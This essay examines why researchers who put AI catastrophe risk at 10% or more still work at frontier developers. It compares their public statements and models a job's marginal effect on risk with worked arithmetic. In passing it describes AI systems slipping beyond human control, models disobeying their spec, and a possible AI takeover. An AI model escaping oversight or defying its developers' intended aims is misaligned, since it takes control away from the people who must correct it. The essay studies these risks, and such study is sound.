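# Why researchers who expect AI catastrophe take or keep jobs at frontier AI developers

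## Who the pessimists inside frontier developers are and what they say

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of them aim to build superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all tasks. Many researchers think such a system could cause an existential catastrophe by killing everyone or permanently taking control of the future from humanity. Their main technical worry is about alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are.

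In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to a syndicated article published on NDTV in September 2026. Some of their employees go further and give their own probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, known in the field's slang as their p(doom).

A pessimist, for present purposes, is someone who has publicly put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at about 10% or more, in figures or in equivalent words. That is a high number for a risk of this size, but it isn't an exotic one among specialists. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances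 would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. (A narrower event can't be likelier than a broader one that contains it, so the gap between those answers mostly shows how much the wording of a question moves them.)

A pessimist can work at a frontier developer (a stayer), resign from one (a leaver), or decline to work at any (a refuser). People in safety roles work to make models less dangerous, people in capability roles work to make them more capable, and some jobs involve both. The puzzle about stayers is why someone who thinks a technology has a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity would help the companies that build it.

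### What a stated probability covers

A p(doom) figure means little until its owner has said which event counts, by when, and on what condition. Take two researchers, Ana and Ben. Ana thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade. Ben thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence. Suppose both of them think it 40% likely that someone builds it within ten years, that a catastrophe, if it comes, follows within the same ten years, and that nothing short of superintelligence could cause one. Ben's probability for the decade is then

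0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04, or 4%.

Ana must believe something much darker about superintelligence itself to arrive at her figure:

0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25, or 25%.

So Ana and Ben both say "10%", but their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of two and a half. The gap shrinks as they consider superintelligence more likely. If both think it 90% likely within the decade, Ben's risk estimate for the decade is 9%, and Ana's risk estimate if superintelligence is built is about 11%.

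Both forms of claim appeared in the same week of September 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a probability for the next decade. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board and safety committee, made a conditional claim, which appears in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. He expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence for good if people build it "without more robust alignment". "Expect" presumably means more than 50%. But he doesn't say there how likely he thinks it is that someone builds superintelligence, or that alignment won't have improved enough by then, so his claim can't be converted into a probability for the decade. He could be less worried than Hubinger overall, or far more.

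Speakers also differ on which event they are estimating. Some mean literal human extinction. Others include permanent loss of control with survivors, or say only that things go very badly. The paths to these outcomes differ too. The same Axios article describes "doom" as a catch-all that runs from people using AI to design biological weapons to AI systems that slip beyond human control. The biological-weapons path may not require superintelligence, which is another reason Ana's figure could exceed Ben's.

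None of these estimates comes from a calculation that someone else could repeat. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI risk, puts the chance at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such an estimate "is really just making a wild guess" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). The wide range of estimates among prominent people supports his point. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. It would therefore be silly to treat 9% and 11% as different positions. But a person can sincerely believe a gut feeling, and still has to decide how to act on it.

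### The statements

Joe Carlsmith wrote the fullest account by a pessimist of why he took a job at a frontier developer. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, where he wrote long reports on AI systems that seek power and led a team that investigated the organisation's core beliefs about AI. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains the move and announces that he will help design the "constitution" or "spec" of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. A model spec sets out the character, values and behaviour a developer wants a model to have. Carlsmith published the post on 3 November 2025, a few days after his last day at Open Philanthropy. He showed it to the communications staff of both organisations beforehand, and wrote that he spoke only for himself.

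In the post, he writes that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has "a significant (read: double-digit) probability of destroying the entire future of the human ...". He gives no date or conditions, and "double-digit" could mean anything from 10% to 99%. The outcome he describes is somewhat broader than extinction, since he also writes of humanity's "full-scale disempowerment". He thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing the catastrophe or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face this directly.

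Carlsmith's earlier estimate was lower, but it covered a narrower question. In the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which he wrote as part of his work at Open Philanthropy, he gave roughly a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070, and called the estimate highly unstable. His 2025 estimate is at least twice as large, but it gives no date and its wording doesn't limit the cause to misaligned systems, so it's unclear exactly how much his view changed. He does write that a year of working through the most promising plan for building superintelligence safely made him more pessimistic. He summarizes the plan as either getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem for us.

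Carlsmith made the career move even though he also believes that no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence, that the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify the risk of building it, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to try. He supports "capability restraint," his term for slowing or halting frontier AI development, especially by enforceable agreement between everyone involved.

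Why go, then? Basically, he thinks that working at Anthropic might be the best way for him to help the transition to advanced AI go well, and that the idea is plausible enough to be worth trying. Before making the case he raises an objection to his own job: most of the danger from misalignment may come from models that disobey their spec, in which case a better spec would not help much. He goes ahead anyway, for these reasons:

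- A model that obeys its spec could still cause a catastrophe, in the way that King Midas got exactly what he asked for.
- There is a lot of ambiguous ground between obeying a spec and flagrantly disobeying it, and that ground may itself bear on the risk of an AI takeover.
- What developers write in a spec probably interacts with their attempts to make models obey it.
- Specs matter for dangers other than misalignment, such as misuse of AI by people who seek power.
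- He would be unsurprised if specs came to matter in high-stakes ways that he doesn't yet foresee.
- He thinks himself especially well placed to do this kind of work.

He also wanted to see up close a process he had written about from a distance for years. He says he isn't sure the decision is right, mostly because he might do more good elsewhere, and that he would leave if he came to think it was a mistake.

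Evan Hubinger's statement is much shorter and reached far more people. In September 2026, when he was Anthropic's alignment science lead, he replied on X to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company with a public warning. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and was not clearly on track to get one. His estimate is the easiest to interpret of all those by Anthropic's researchers because it specifies the event and the time span and sets no condition, though it gives only a lower bound.

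GDN Online reported that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", a qualification that many retellings dropped. He worried that the technology might soon develop and improve itself to the point where it threatened humanity's existence, but he did not explain how it would kill people. His estimate is therefore mostly about future systems, including ones that his own employer may build.

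The September post does not really explain why Hubinger works at Anthropic. He gave his reasons in January 2023 in *Why I'm joining Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2023), which announced his move from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. He had worked at OpenAI before MIRI. His most basic reason was that "things are heating up" and that it would be valuable to be "closer to the action". He found current language models "quite scary", saw a lot of work to do in understanding them, and expected being nearer to them to improve both his theoretical and his experimental research. He also thought Anthropic was doing some of the best safety work of any organisation, and was impressed that it had done capability work without publishing it.

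He acknowledged that Anthropic was "undoubtedly" making its models more capable, and that this had bad effects outside the company, such as more competition between developers. But he argued that high-variance bets, which make both very good and very bad results more likely, can make sense for someone whose estimate of existential risk is "on the pessimistic side". If disaster is the default outcome, a bet that fails makes things only a little worse, while one that succeeds might prevent the disaster. He had in mind building cutting-edge models to do cutting-edge safety research and gain leverage over other developers, with precautions such as keeping capability advances unpublished. Even so, he called himself "quite uncertain" about Anthropic's strategy.

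Hubinger gave his reasons more than three and a half years before he gave his number, and the company, its models and its rivals all changed a great deal in between. His view of his employer seems to have stayed favourable. On his profile at the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, Hubinger, by then head of Anthropic's alignment stress-testing, called the company "very good" and noted that he worked there. In the 2023 post, he had publicly described himself as a pessimist before he started at Anthropic, when he was leaving a non-profit. That is evidence that his September 2026 statement was sincere, though some readers took it for fear marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing at a possible value of about $2 trillion.

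Samuel Marks also responded to the same resignation with a thread, writing in a personal capacity. Axios describes him as Anthropic's scalable-oversight lead, while Nolan describes him as the leader of its Cognitive Oversight team. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", that this could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. He wrote that existing methods can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align them, and that the plan, insofar as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align the current ones.

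In the thread, Marks says developers carry on despite the risk because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers who would abuse the technology or build it less safely. He explains his own work separately: "I hope my work will reduce the chance of these extinction-level bad outcomes." He says AI "could cause human extinction" but doesn't say whether he thinks the chance is at least 10%, so strictly speaking the thread doesn't make him a pessimist. He is a borderline case, included because he clearly states a reason that a worried safety researcher might have for staying.

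Holden Karnofsky is borderline in a different way. He cofounded Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and joined Anthropic in early 2025. By July he was advising the company on how to prepare for risks from advanced AI, and spending much of his time on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic will apply as its models grow more capable. *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* is a long interview with him from that month by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. The editors' summary attributes to him "roughly 50/50 odds on things going well even if we remain reckless".

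That figure is the editors' paraphrase, it is conditional on humanity staying reckless, and "not going well" could include outcomes short of an existential catastrophe. Karnofsky seems to think the world currently meets that condition, since he rates humanity's handling of AI "pretty close to a 0" on a scale from 0 to 10. If existential catastrophes make up a fifth of the probability that things don't go well, the figure implies about a 10% chance of one if humanity stays reckless. He also calls the situation terrifying and thinks that if everyone shared his views, the world would probably pause AI development. His remark about a 10% chance of destroying the world is easy to misquote. He is imagining a competitor who would happily accept that risk in return for a 10% chance of the most successful business of all time, and he immediately adds that he does not feel that way himself.

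Karnofsky's main reason for working at Anthropic is that only a company competing at the frontier can reduce AI risk in certain ways. Such a company can develop cheap safety measures that others then adopt, press competitors to behave more responsibly, and gather evidence about what powerful models do. He also thinks many rivals don't want to slow down at all and would welcome Anthropic's departure. His third reason is personal and applies to hardly anyone else. He is married to Anthropic's president and cofounder, so nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked. Since neutrality is mainly what a non-profit would offer him, he gives up less by joining Anthropic. He doesn't claim that everyone who cares about AI safety should work there.

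Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the most quoted estimate, which is useful mainly for comparison. Asked for his p(doom) at a public event in September 2025, he said that he hated the term and put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Later reports give his range as 10% to 25%. He set no date, and the outcome he described is vague. His decision also differs from an employee's, because he has a large say in whether the company competes at all, while an employee chooses whether to join or leave a company that will exist either way.

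Here are the statements side by side.

| Person and role at the time | Date | Estimate, in the speaker's terms | Time span and condition | Main reason for being there | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Carlsmith, joining Anthropic to work on Claude's spec | November 2025 | "Double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future | Neither stated | Possibly his best way to help; well placed to improve the spec; wants direct contact with frontier development | Carlsmith |
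| Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead, Anthropic | September 2026 (reason: January 2023) | More than 10% that AI kills all humans | Next decade; no condition | To do better safety research close to current models, at a company with leverage over others | Axios; *Why I'm joining Anthropic* |
| Holden Karnofsky, adviser on risks from advanced AI, Anthropic | July 2025 | "Roughly 50/50" on things going well (editors' paraphrase) | No date; if humanity stays reckless | Some ways to reduce risk need a competitive frontier company; rivals would race anyway | 80,000 Hours |
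| Samuel Marks, oversight research lead, Anthropic (borderline) | September 2026 | No figure; AI "could cause human extinction" or similar | Possibly the next few years | Hopes his safety research lowers the chance | Marks |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive, Anthropic (for comparison) | September 2025 | 25% that things go "really, really badly"; 10–25% in later reports | Neither stated | An executive's position, outside the comparison of reasons | Axios; Axios |

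Some other insiders sound just as worried. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI is advancing fast and that the world isn't ready for it, and he predicted that developers would choose to slow down (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *The Singularity Paradox*, by a newsletter writer who signs himself Alberto, also lists Jason Wolfe of OpenAI among the worried staff. These remarks show that concern isn't limited to Anthropic, but we can't tell from them whether any of the three men would put the risk at 2% or at 40%, which matters a good deal for what a person ought to do about it.

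### Four kinds of reason

The speakers give four kinds of reasons in these statements. Most give more than one kind, and each kind can be sound or unsound independently of the others.

The simplest reason they give is that the research is useful. A researcher inside a frontier developer studies the most capable models, finds out how to make them safer, and so lowers the risk. This is Marks's whole explanation and the core of Hubinger's. Carlsmith's work on the spec fits here too, though it is closer to philosophy and drafting than to experiments. The argument depends on tractability, meaning how much extra work on a problem improves the chance of solving it. Karnofsky thinks tractability has risen sharply. He says safety work used to be frustrating and speculative, but now there are dozens of well-defined projects in which people can find out whether they have succeeded. The argument also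 requires that the work go better inside a developer than outside it, since otherwise it is only a reason to do safety research somewhere.

Another argument is that someone will build superintelligence anyway, so it is better if careful people are among the builders. Karnofsky, who makes this argument most forcefully, thinks that if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly. Other people would supply the investment and much of the talent, and he thinks the result would on balance be worse. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it otherwise. Philosophers and career advisers discuss this as replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if this person did not. The argument can be about the company (if Anthropic stopped, would others fill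 its place?) or the employee (if this researcher declined, who would take the job?). Marks uses the company version to explain what developers do, but not to explain his own choice.

Carlsmith develops the third kind of reason, which is that a role can be good even if the company is doubtful. His first-pass view is that Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like. The question isn't decisive for him, because a particular job there could be worth doing even if the company did more harm than good. He mentions Hubinger and another Anthropic researcher, Ethan Perez, as people whose work there seems right to him. On this view, a job should be judged by its marginal effect, meaning the difference one person's choice makes to the total risk. By itself this is a weaker reason than the others, because it can defeat an objection to taking the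 job without giving anyone a reason to want it.

The last kind is influence from inside. An employee may learn things that outsiders can't, argue for caution in company decisions, and help the company set a better example or warn the world. Carlsmith lists things that frontier developers are unusually well placed to do: modelling good industry practice, sharing demonstrations of alarming behaviour in their models, supporting the right sort of regulation and pauses, and "freaking out at the right time" if the evidence calls for it. He is wary, though, of any story in which Anthropic does these things at a heavy cost to its business. Hubinger's leverage over other developers and Karnofsky's three routes to impact are also influence of this kind.

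The syndicated article on NDTV lists three reasons that people usually attribute to the companies. Some builders think the benefits are worth the risk, some think nobody can make dangerous AI safe without building it first, and many believe the winner of the race takes everything, so the responsible party should get there first. The second reason resembles the pessimists' argument about useful research, and the third is their argument about a less careful rival. The first has no counterpart among their main reasons, and Carlsmith rejects it outright given the present state of knowledge. The NDTV list doesn't include the pessimists' argument about having a good role in a doubtful company, because only an individual can have that reason. A pessimist could accept it and still think the company ought not to exist.

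### Who is missing

Carlsmith, Hubinger, Karnofsky and Marks all work at Anthropic, but this does not show that Anthropic has nearly all the pessimists. Anthropic presents itself as the developer most concerned with safety, which probably draws such people. Several of the four also regularly published long arguments about AI before they arrived, and someone at Google DeepMind with the same fears but no blog would be much harder to find. Karnofsky and Carlsmith came from the same grantmaker, and Hubinger came from a small research institute with a strong culture of writing things down.

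All four also hold safety roles. Their work might indirectly shorten the path to superintelligence, but none of them has the main job of making models more capable. Their reasons therefore don't explain why an equally frightened engineer would work on speeding up training runs. That engineer could much less easily justify the job by pointing to useful research, and would have to rely more on the argument about less careful rivals.

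Nobody knows how many colleagues share their view. Marks thinks concern rises with seniority, and Alberto says most people fear what they are building, but Marks offers only an insider's impression and neither gives a count. The closest available figure comes from an open letter of July 2026, in which employees of several frontier developers asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reports more than 1,100 signatories, including Anthropic cofounders and OpenAI's chief scientist, while Nolan reports more than 1,300. Marks signed, and described the aim as slowing down to work out how to build AI more safely. But a person can want such tools with a p(doom) of 3%, or for reasons unrelated to extinction, and signing the letter doesn't explain why someone keeps working at a frontier developer.

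Most staff of frontier developers have not published their reasons for working there. Those who have may have better reasons than the rest, because a good justification is easier to publish. Timing also slants the accounts by Carlsmith, who wrote just before he started, and Hubinger, who wrote in the week before he did. Both were newly hopeful about jobs they had not yet done.

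## What a high risk estimate implies about taking the job

Many people who read the warnings of September 2026 decided that the speakers couldn't mean them. Sean Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* (2026), lists the explanations he came across: the warnings were a campaign for AI regulation, self-promotion, or a way to push up the price of AI shares. Some readers thought sincerity was impossible, because a person who really believed this would be "bombing datacenters instead of posting on Twitter". A calmer version of the objection is that Hubinger would quit if he thought there was a one-in-ten chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade, so the fact that he hasn't quit shows that he doesn't think so.

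Others accept that the researchers are sincere and conclude that they don't care. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026), wrote that Anthropic's staff had declared "no interest in stopping". Neither Hubinger nor Marks says that in the posts Newport quotes, and Marks had signed the July letter asking for tools to slow AI development. Newport seems to have inferred it from their decision to keep working there.

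Both inferences confuse the total risk, meaning the probability of catastrophe, with the effect of one person's choice of job on that probability. A researcher can find the total risk terrifying and still think that her work slightly reduces it. If she is right about her work, quitting would make catastrophe slightly more likely.

Axios captured the public reaction by imagining Boeing's head of safety telling you before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe. A sensible passenger would refuse to board and so escape the danger, but a researcher who resigns from Anthropic is still exposed to it, because her resignation only changes who works on the technology. Whether the head of safety should resign is a hard question that depends on what he can fix from inside, who would replace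 him, and whether his leaving would ground the fleet.

The total risk matters a great deal to whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the book's online supplement, points out that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. A 10% risk is ten thousand times higher, and a government that believed the risk was that high would have strong reason to shut the project down.

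An employee can't shut the project down by leaving. Newport wants companies to stop developing AI agents that run unsupervised for days with hacking tools and few limits on their actions, and he thinks they could do so with almost no loss of revenue. If he's right, that is a strong argument about what Anthropic should do, but it has very little bearing on whether a member of the alignment team should resign. *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* (Mint, 2026) is better directed, because it asks Anthropic's leaders, if they are truly frightened, to reconcile their fears with the company's strategy. Executives can slow a company down, so they owe a fuller explanation than an engineer does.

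The bombing version of the objection fails for the same reason. Goedecke points out that nobody can bomb every data centre in the world, so an attack wouldn't remove the danger. A person can also think violence is wrong, however frightened she is.

### How much staying reveals about belief

Staying could still be weak evidence of disbelief, if doubters stay more often than believers do. Suppose that 95% of doubters and 85% of sincere pessimists remain in their jobs in a given year (these figures are invented). An observer who starts at 50% on whether a certain employee is sincere, and then learns that she stayed, should move to

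0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.95) ≈ 0.47, or 47%.

That is a very small change. To conclude confidently that a researcher who stays doesn't believe their own risk estimate, an observer has to assume that nearly everyone who sincerely expects catastrophe leaves, which is the point in dispute.

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation prompted Hubinger's post, offers some more direct evidence. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", but that at Anthropic "the stakes are well-understood". This is one man's impression, but he was accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives, so he had no obvious reason to flatter his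 former colleagues. If he's right, the charge of disbelief applies to many of OpenAI's staff but not to most of Anthropic's.

Goedecke defends the researchers' sincerity by pointing to their history. People in this field have written about the danger since the mid-2000s, long before there was a product to promote, and Yudkowsky has published papers about it since at least 2008. This makes the whole idea hard to dismiss as a publicity stunt. But Goedecke uses "AI researcher" to mean more or less anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone, so the history he cites doesn't show whether a particular company engineer holds that view. It does fit Hubinger, who called himself a pessimist before he joined Anthropic.

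Yudkowsky and Soares make a subtler version of the charge. They think that what people say in public, what they tell themselves, and what they expect can all differ. Someone may find the arguments convincing in the abstract and never picture their own friends dead. Their example is a remark by someone about to start a leading AI company, who said that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark shows no grief or horror, and no urge to do anything about the problem. They offer this explanation as a guess about psychology. It is more plausible than the simple objection because it relies on how people talk rather than on the fact that they have a job. It applies best to people who joke about the danger, and is harder to apply to Carlsmith, who wrote that everyone who works at Anthropic should face the risk directly.

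The same essay describes an engineer who thinks everyone will probably die and that his own actions barely affect the odds. As he sees it, refusing the job wouldn't save the world, while accepting it would get him a six- or seven-figure salary, exciting tools and the respect of important people in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares think cynics make too much of this explanation, though they report that some people at AI labs say openly that the race is inevitable and that they might as well have fun. Such a person would be sincere about his p(doom) and still have a terrible reason for staying. So to judge a researcher's decision to stay, we need to know whether her job makes the catastrophe less likely, as well as whether she means what she says.

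### Comparing the job with its best alternative

Let P be the total risk if a researcher spent her career on something irrelevant to AI. Suppose her work at a frontier developer would lower that risk by s. The job would also raise the risk by a, because her presence speeds up the company's progress, or adds to its prestige and helps it recruit. Her best alternative, perhaps at a university or an advocacy group, would lower the risk by b, after subtracting any harm it does. Then

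risk if she takes the job = P − s + a

risk if she takes the alternative = P − b

and the job leaves the world safer when

s − a > b.

The total risk, P, is on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels. If s is 8 per million, a is 3 and b is 4, the job lowers the risk by 1 per million more than the alternative does. At a total risk of 10%, she is choosing between 99,995 chances in a million of catastrophe with the job and 99,996 with the alternative. At 60%, the figures are 599,995 and 599,996, so the job is better by the same amount.

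A change of one in a million in the risk of extinction hardly matters to an engineer who cares only about himself, because his own chance of dying barely moves and he gets the whole salary. But there are roughly eight billion people, so for someone who cares about all of them, the same change amounts to 8,000 lives in expectation and can be the most important consideration in their career. It would therefore be strange for a pessimist to take the job without checking whether s − a exceeds b, and failing to check would be better evidence of disbelief than staying in the job.

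Whether she should quit depends partly on b, how much she would reduce the risk by doing something else. If she would leave to become a farmer, b is zero, and the job only has to do more good than harm to be worth keeping. If she would otherwise run a first-rate research group outside the industry, staying at Anthropic could be a mistake even if her job there is fairly useful.

The comparison also explains how two people can reasonably make opposite choices even if they agree about the total risk. Coxon and Hubinger both took extinction seriously and worked at the same company. Pretraining makes models more capable, so for Coxon's job a was probably large and s small. Hubinger leads an alignment team, so his s could be much larger if safety research inside a developer is as useful as he hopes.

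Paul Christiano decided to join the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In his *personal statement on joining the openai board* (2026), he puts the risk, presumably of the "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" he warns about earlier in the statement, at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. His three-year figure is higher than the minimum Hubinger gave for ten years, although Hubinger was estimating the chance that AI kills everyone. Christiano says that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not currently on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he is joining because "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk."

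That argument about marginal effect depends heavily on OpenAI rising to the occasion, and Christiano doesn't say how likely that is or how much his presence would help. One commenter asked him what his presence would get done that had not been done before, which amounts to asking for an estimate of s. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will sit on the committee that oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI and will be a non-voting observer on the company's own board. Another commenter thought technical work at OpenAI was unethical because the company would turn it into capability progress, but found this oversight role defensible. In terms of the comparison, that commenter thinks a varies enough between jobs at one company to change the answer.

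The harm from joining needn't come from technical work. A critic in the same discussion, a former OpenAI affiliate, thinks that the company has historically led safety researchers to behave with less integrity, and that by joining, Christiano has in effect committed himself not to speak honestly about AI companies. The critic left a community of safety researchers over this. If he's right, *a* should include the loss of an independent voice. That loss is hard to quantify, but leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero.

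The timing of the risk also matters. Christiano puts 4 of his 15 percentage points of risk in the first year and 11 in the next two. A new employee who needs a year to become useful can affect at most those 11 points. If most of the risk fell in the first year, she could affect far less of it, even though the total would still be 15%. Her s therefore depends on when the risk falls as well as on how good her research is.

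### How the total risk changes the size of the effect

The researcher's effect on the risk must depend somewhat on the total risk, though so far it has been treated as a fixed number of chances in a million. If catastrophe is nearly certain or nearly impossible, there isn't much room for anyone to change its probability.

A better way to measure small effects is in log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

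L = ln(P ÷ (1 − P)).

The log-odds scale suits a situation in which safety work has to pass an unknown threshold. If our uncertainty about the threshold follows a logistic distribution, which looks roughly like a bell curve, each extra unit of progress lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by the same amount, however far away success seems.

The slope of P with respect to L is P(1 − P). A small log-odds shift d therefore changes the probability by about d × P(1 − P). Now let s′, a′ and b′ be the job's benefit, its harm and the alternative's benefit, all as small shifts in log-odds. The job beats the alternative by about

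P(1 − P) × (s′ − a′ − b′).

The total risk reappears only as a multiplier, which is positive for every P between 0 and 1. It can therefore change the size of the job's advantage but can't turn it into a disadvantage. The table shows the effect when that advantage is 0.0001 in log-odds.

| Total risk P | P(1 − P) | Advantage of the job |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.1 per million |
| 10% | 0.09 | 9 per million |
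| 50% | 0.25 | 25 per million |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 4.75 per million |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 per million |

The value of the work rises with the estimated risk up to 50%, then falls. Someone who puts the risk at 95% should expect about half as much benefit from the same research as someone who puts it at 10%. At Yampolskiy's 99.99%, there is very little to gain. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* quotes Yudkowsky saying that when survival is unlikely enough, doubling our chances feels like going "from 0% to 0%". But a 99.99% estimate doesn't give a researcher reason to switch to another way of lowering the risk, because it reduces the value of every such option by the same factor. She may reasonably decide to work on a different problem or spend more time with her family.

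*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* suggests in its title that there is little need to argue about p(doom). A reply objects that such forecasts help people decide how much to spend on each cause, and can determine whether an intervention is good or bad. The reply gives the example of racing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A government deciding whether to race has to weigh the chance of an accident against the harm that someone else might do by getting there first.

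The objection is correct, as an invented example shows. Suppose racing lowers the chance that a hostile power gets AGI first by 5 percentage points, and raises the risk of an accident by a fifth of its current level. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad should favour racing if the accident risk is 10%, because racing would add only 2 points. If the risk is 40%, racing would add 8 points, and she should oppose it.

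The log-odds result doesn't apply to racing because racing trades one danger against another, and its harm grows with the risk of an accident while its benefit doesn't. An engineer who joins a developer to help it win the race is making this trade, so she needs a reasonably good estimate of the total risk. An alignment researcher who cares only about preventing AI catastrophe needs it less.

### Two people who both say 60%

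The reason behind a person's risk estimate can matter more than the estimate itself, even if she cares only about preventing catastrophe. The log-odds calculation uses the same benefit for the job whatever makes the situation dangerous, but the benefit of alignment research probably depends on the source of the danger. The research might work well if the problem is merely difficult, and be useless if no amount of research could solve it in time.

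This example uses illustrative numbers and divides possible worlds into three kinds. In "winnable" worlds, alignment is hard but research can help, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.6. In "halt-needed" worlds, research can't succeed at anything like the current pace of development, and only a halt to frontier development would help. A halt is unlikely, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.9. In the remaining worlds, the problem solves itself and there is no catastrophe.

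Person A gives a probability of 0.7 to winnable worlds and 0.2 to halt-needed ones. Person B gives them 0.1 and 0.6. Their total risk estimates are

A: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42 + 0.18 = 0.60

B: 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.06 + 0.54 = 0.60.

If a journalist asked them for their p(doom), both would say 60%.

Now offer both of them the same safety job. In winnable worlds their research would cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 per million. In both dangerous kinds of world, their presence would raise it by 2 per million by speeding up the company. The net reduction in risk, per million, is

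A: 0.7 × (10 − 2) − 0.2 × 2 = 5.2

B: 0.1 × (10 − 2) − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4.

A estimates that the job lowers the risk by 5.2 per million, and B estimates that it raises the risk by 0.4 per million. A should therefore take the job if she has no better option, and B should refuse it even if her alternative is to do nothing. Their estimates differ only because they disagree about which kind of world they are probably in, since they agree about what the job does in each kind. The headline figure of 60% doesn't show this disagreement.

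Here the harm is a fifth of the benefit, so the job lowers the risk when winnable worlds make up more than a fifth of the probability of dangerous worlds. That share is 7/9, or 78%, for A and 1/7, or 14%, for B. B's share is close enough to the threshold that a different guess about the harm could change her answer. Here is the net reduction in risk for different values of the harm.

| Harm in dangerous worlds, per million | A's net reduction, per million | B's net reduction, per million |
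|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 5.2 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 8 | −0.2 | −4.6 |

B would take the job if the harm were 1 in a million rather than 2. A would give it up only if the harm reached about 8 in a million. Nobody can currently measure one person's effect on extinction risk to within a few chances in a million, so B and her critics could reasonably disagree for a long time.

B also has a reason to refuse the job that doesn't depend on the harm it might do. Suppose she could instead campaign for a halt, which would cut the chance of catastrophe by 5 per million in halt-needed worlds and do nothing elsewhere. By her estimates, the campaign would lower the risk by 0.6 × 5 = 3 per million, while even a harmless safety job would lower it by only 0.1 × 10 = 1 per million. By A's estimates, the same campaign would lower the risk by 0.2 × 5 = 1 per million, much less than the 5.2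 per million from the job. So the advice to campaign outside the industry can be right for B and wrong for A, even though they have the same skills and the same p(doom).

Yudkowsky and Soares are clearly more like B, and put even more of their probability on worlds where only a halt helps. Hubinger's decision to do research at Anthropic makes more sense for someone like A. Christiano is harder to place. He believes that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination, which sounds like B. But he also thinks that developers can improve matters a lot on their own by strengthening safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about the danger.

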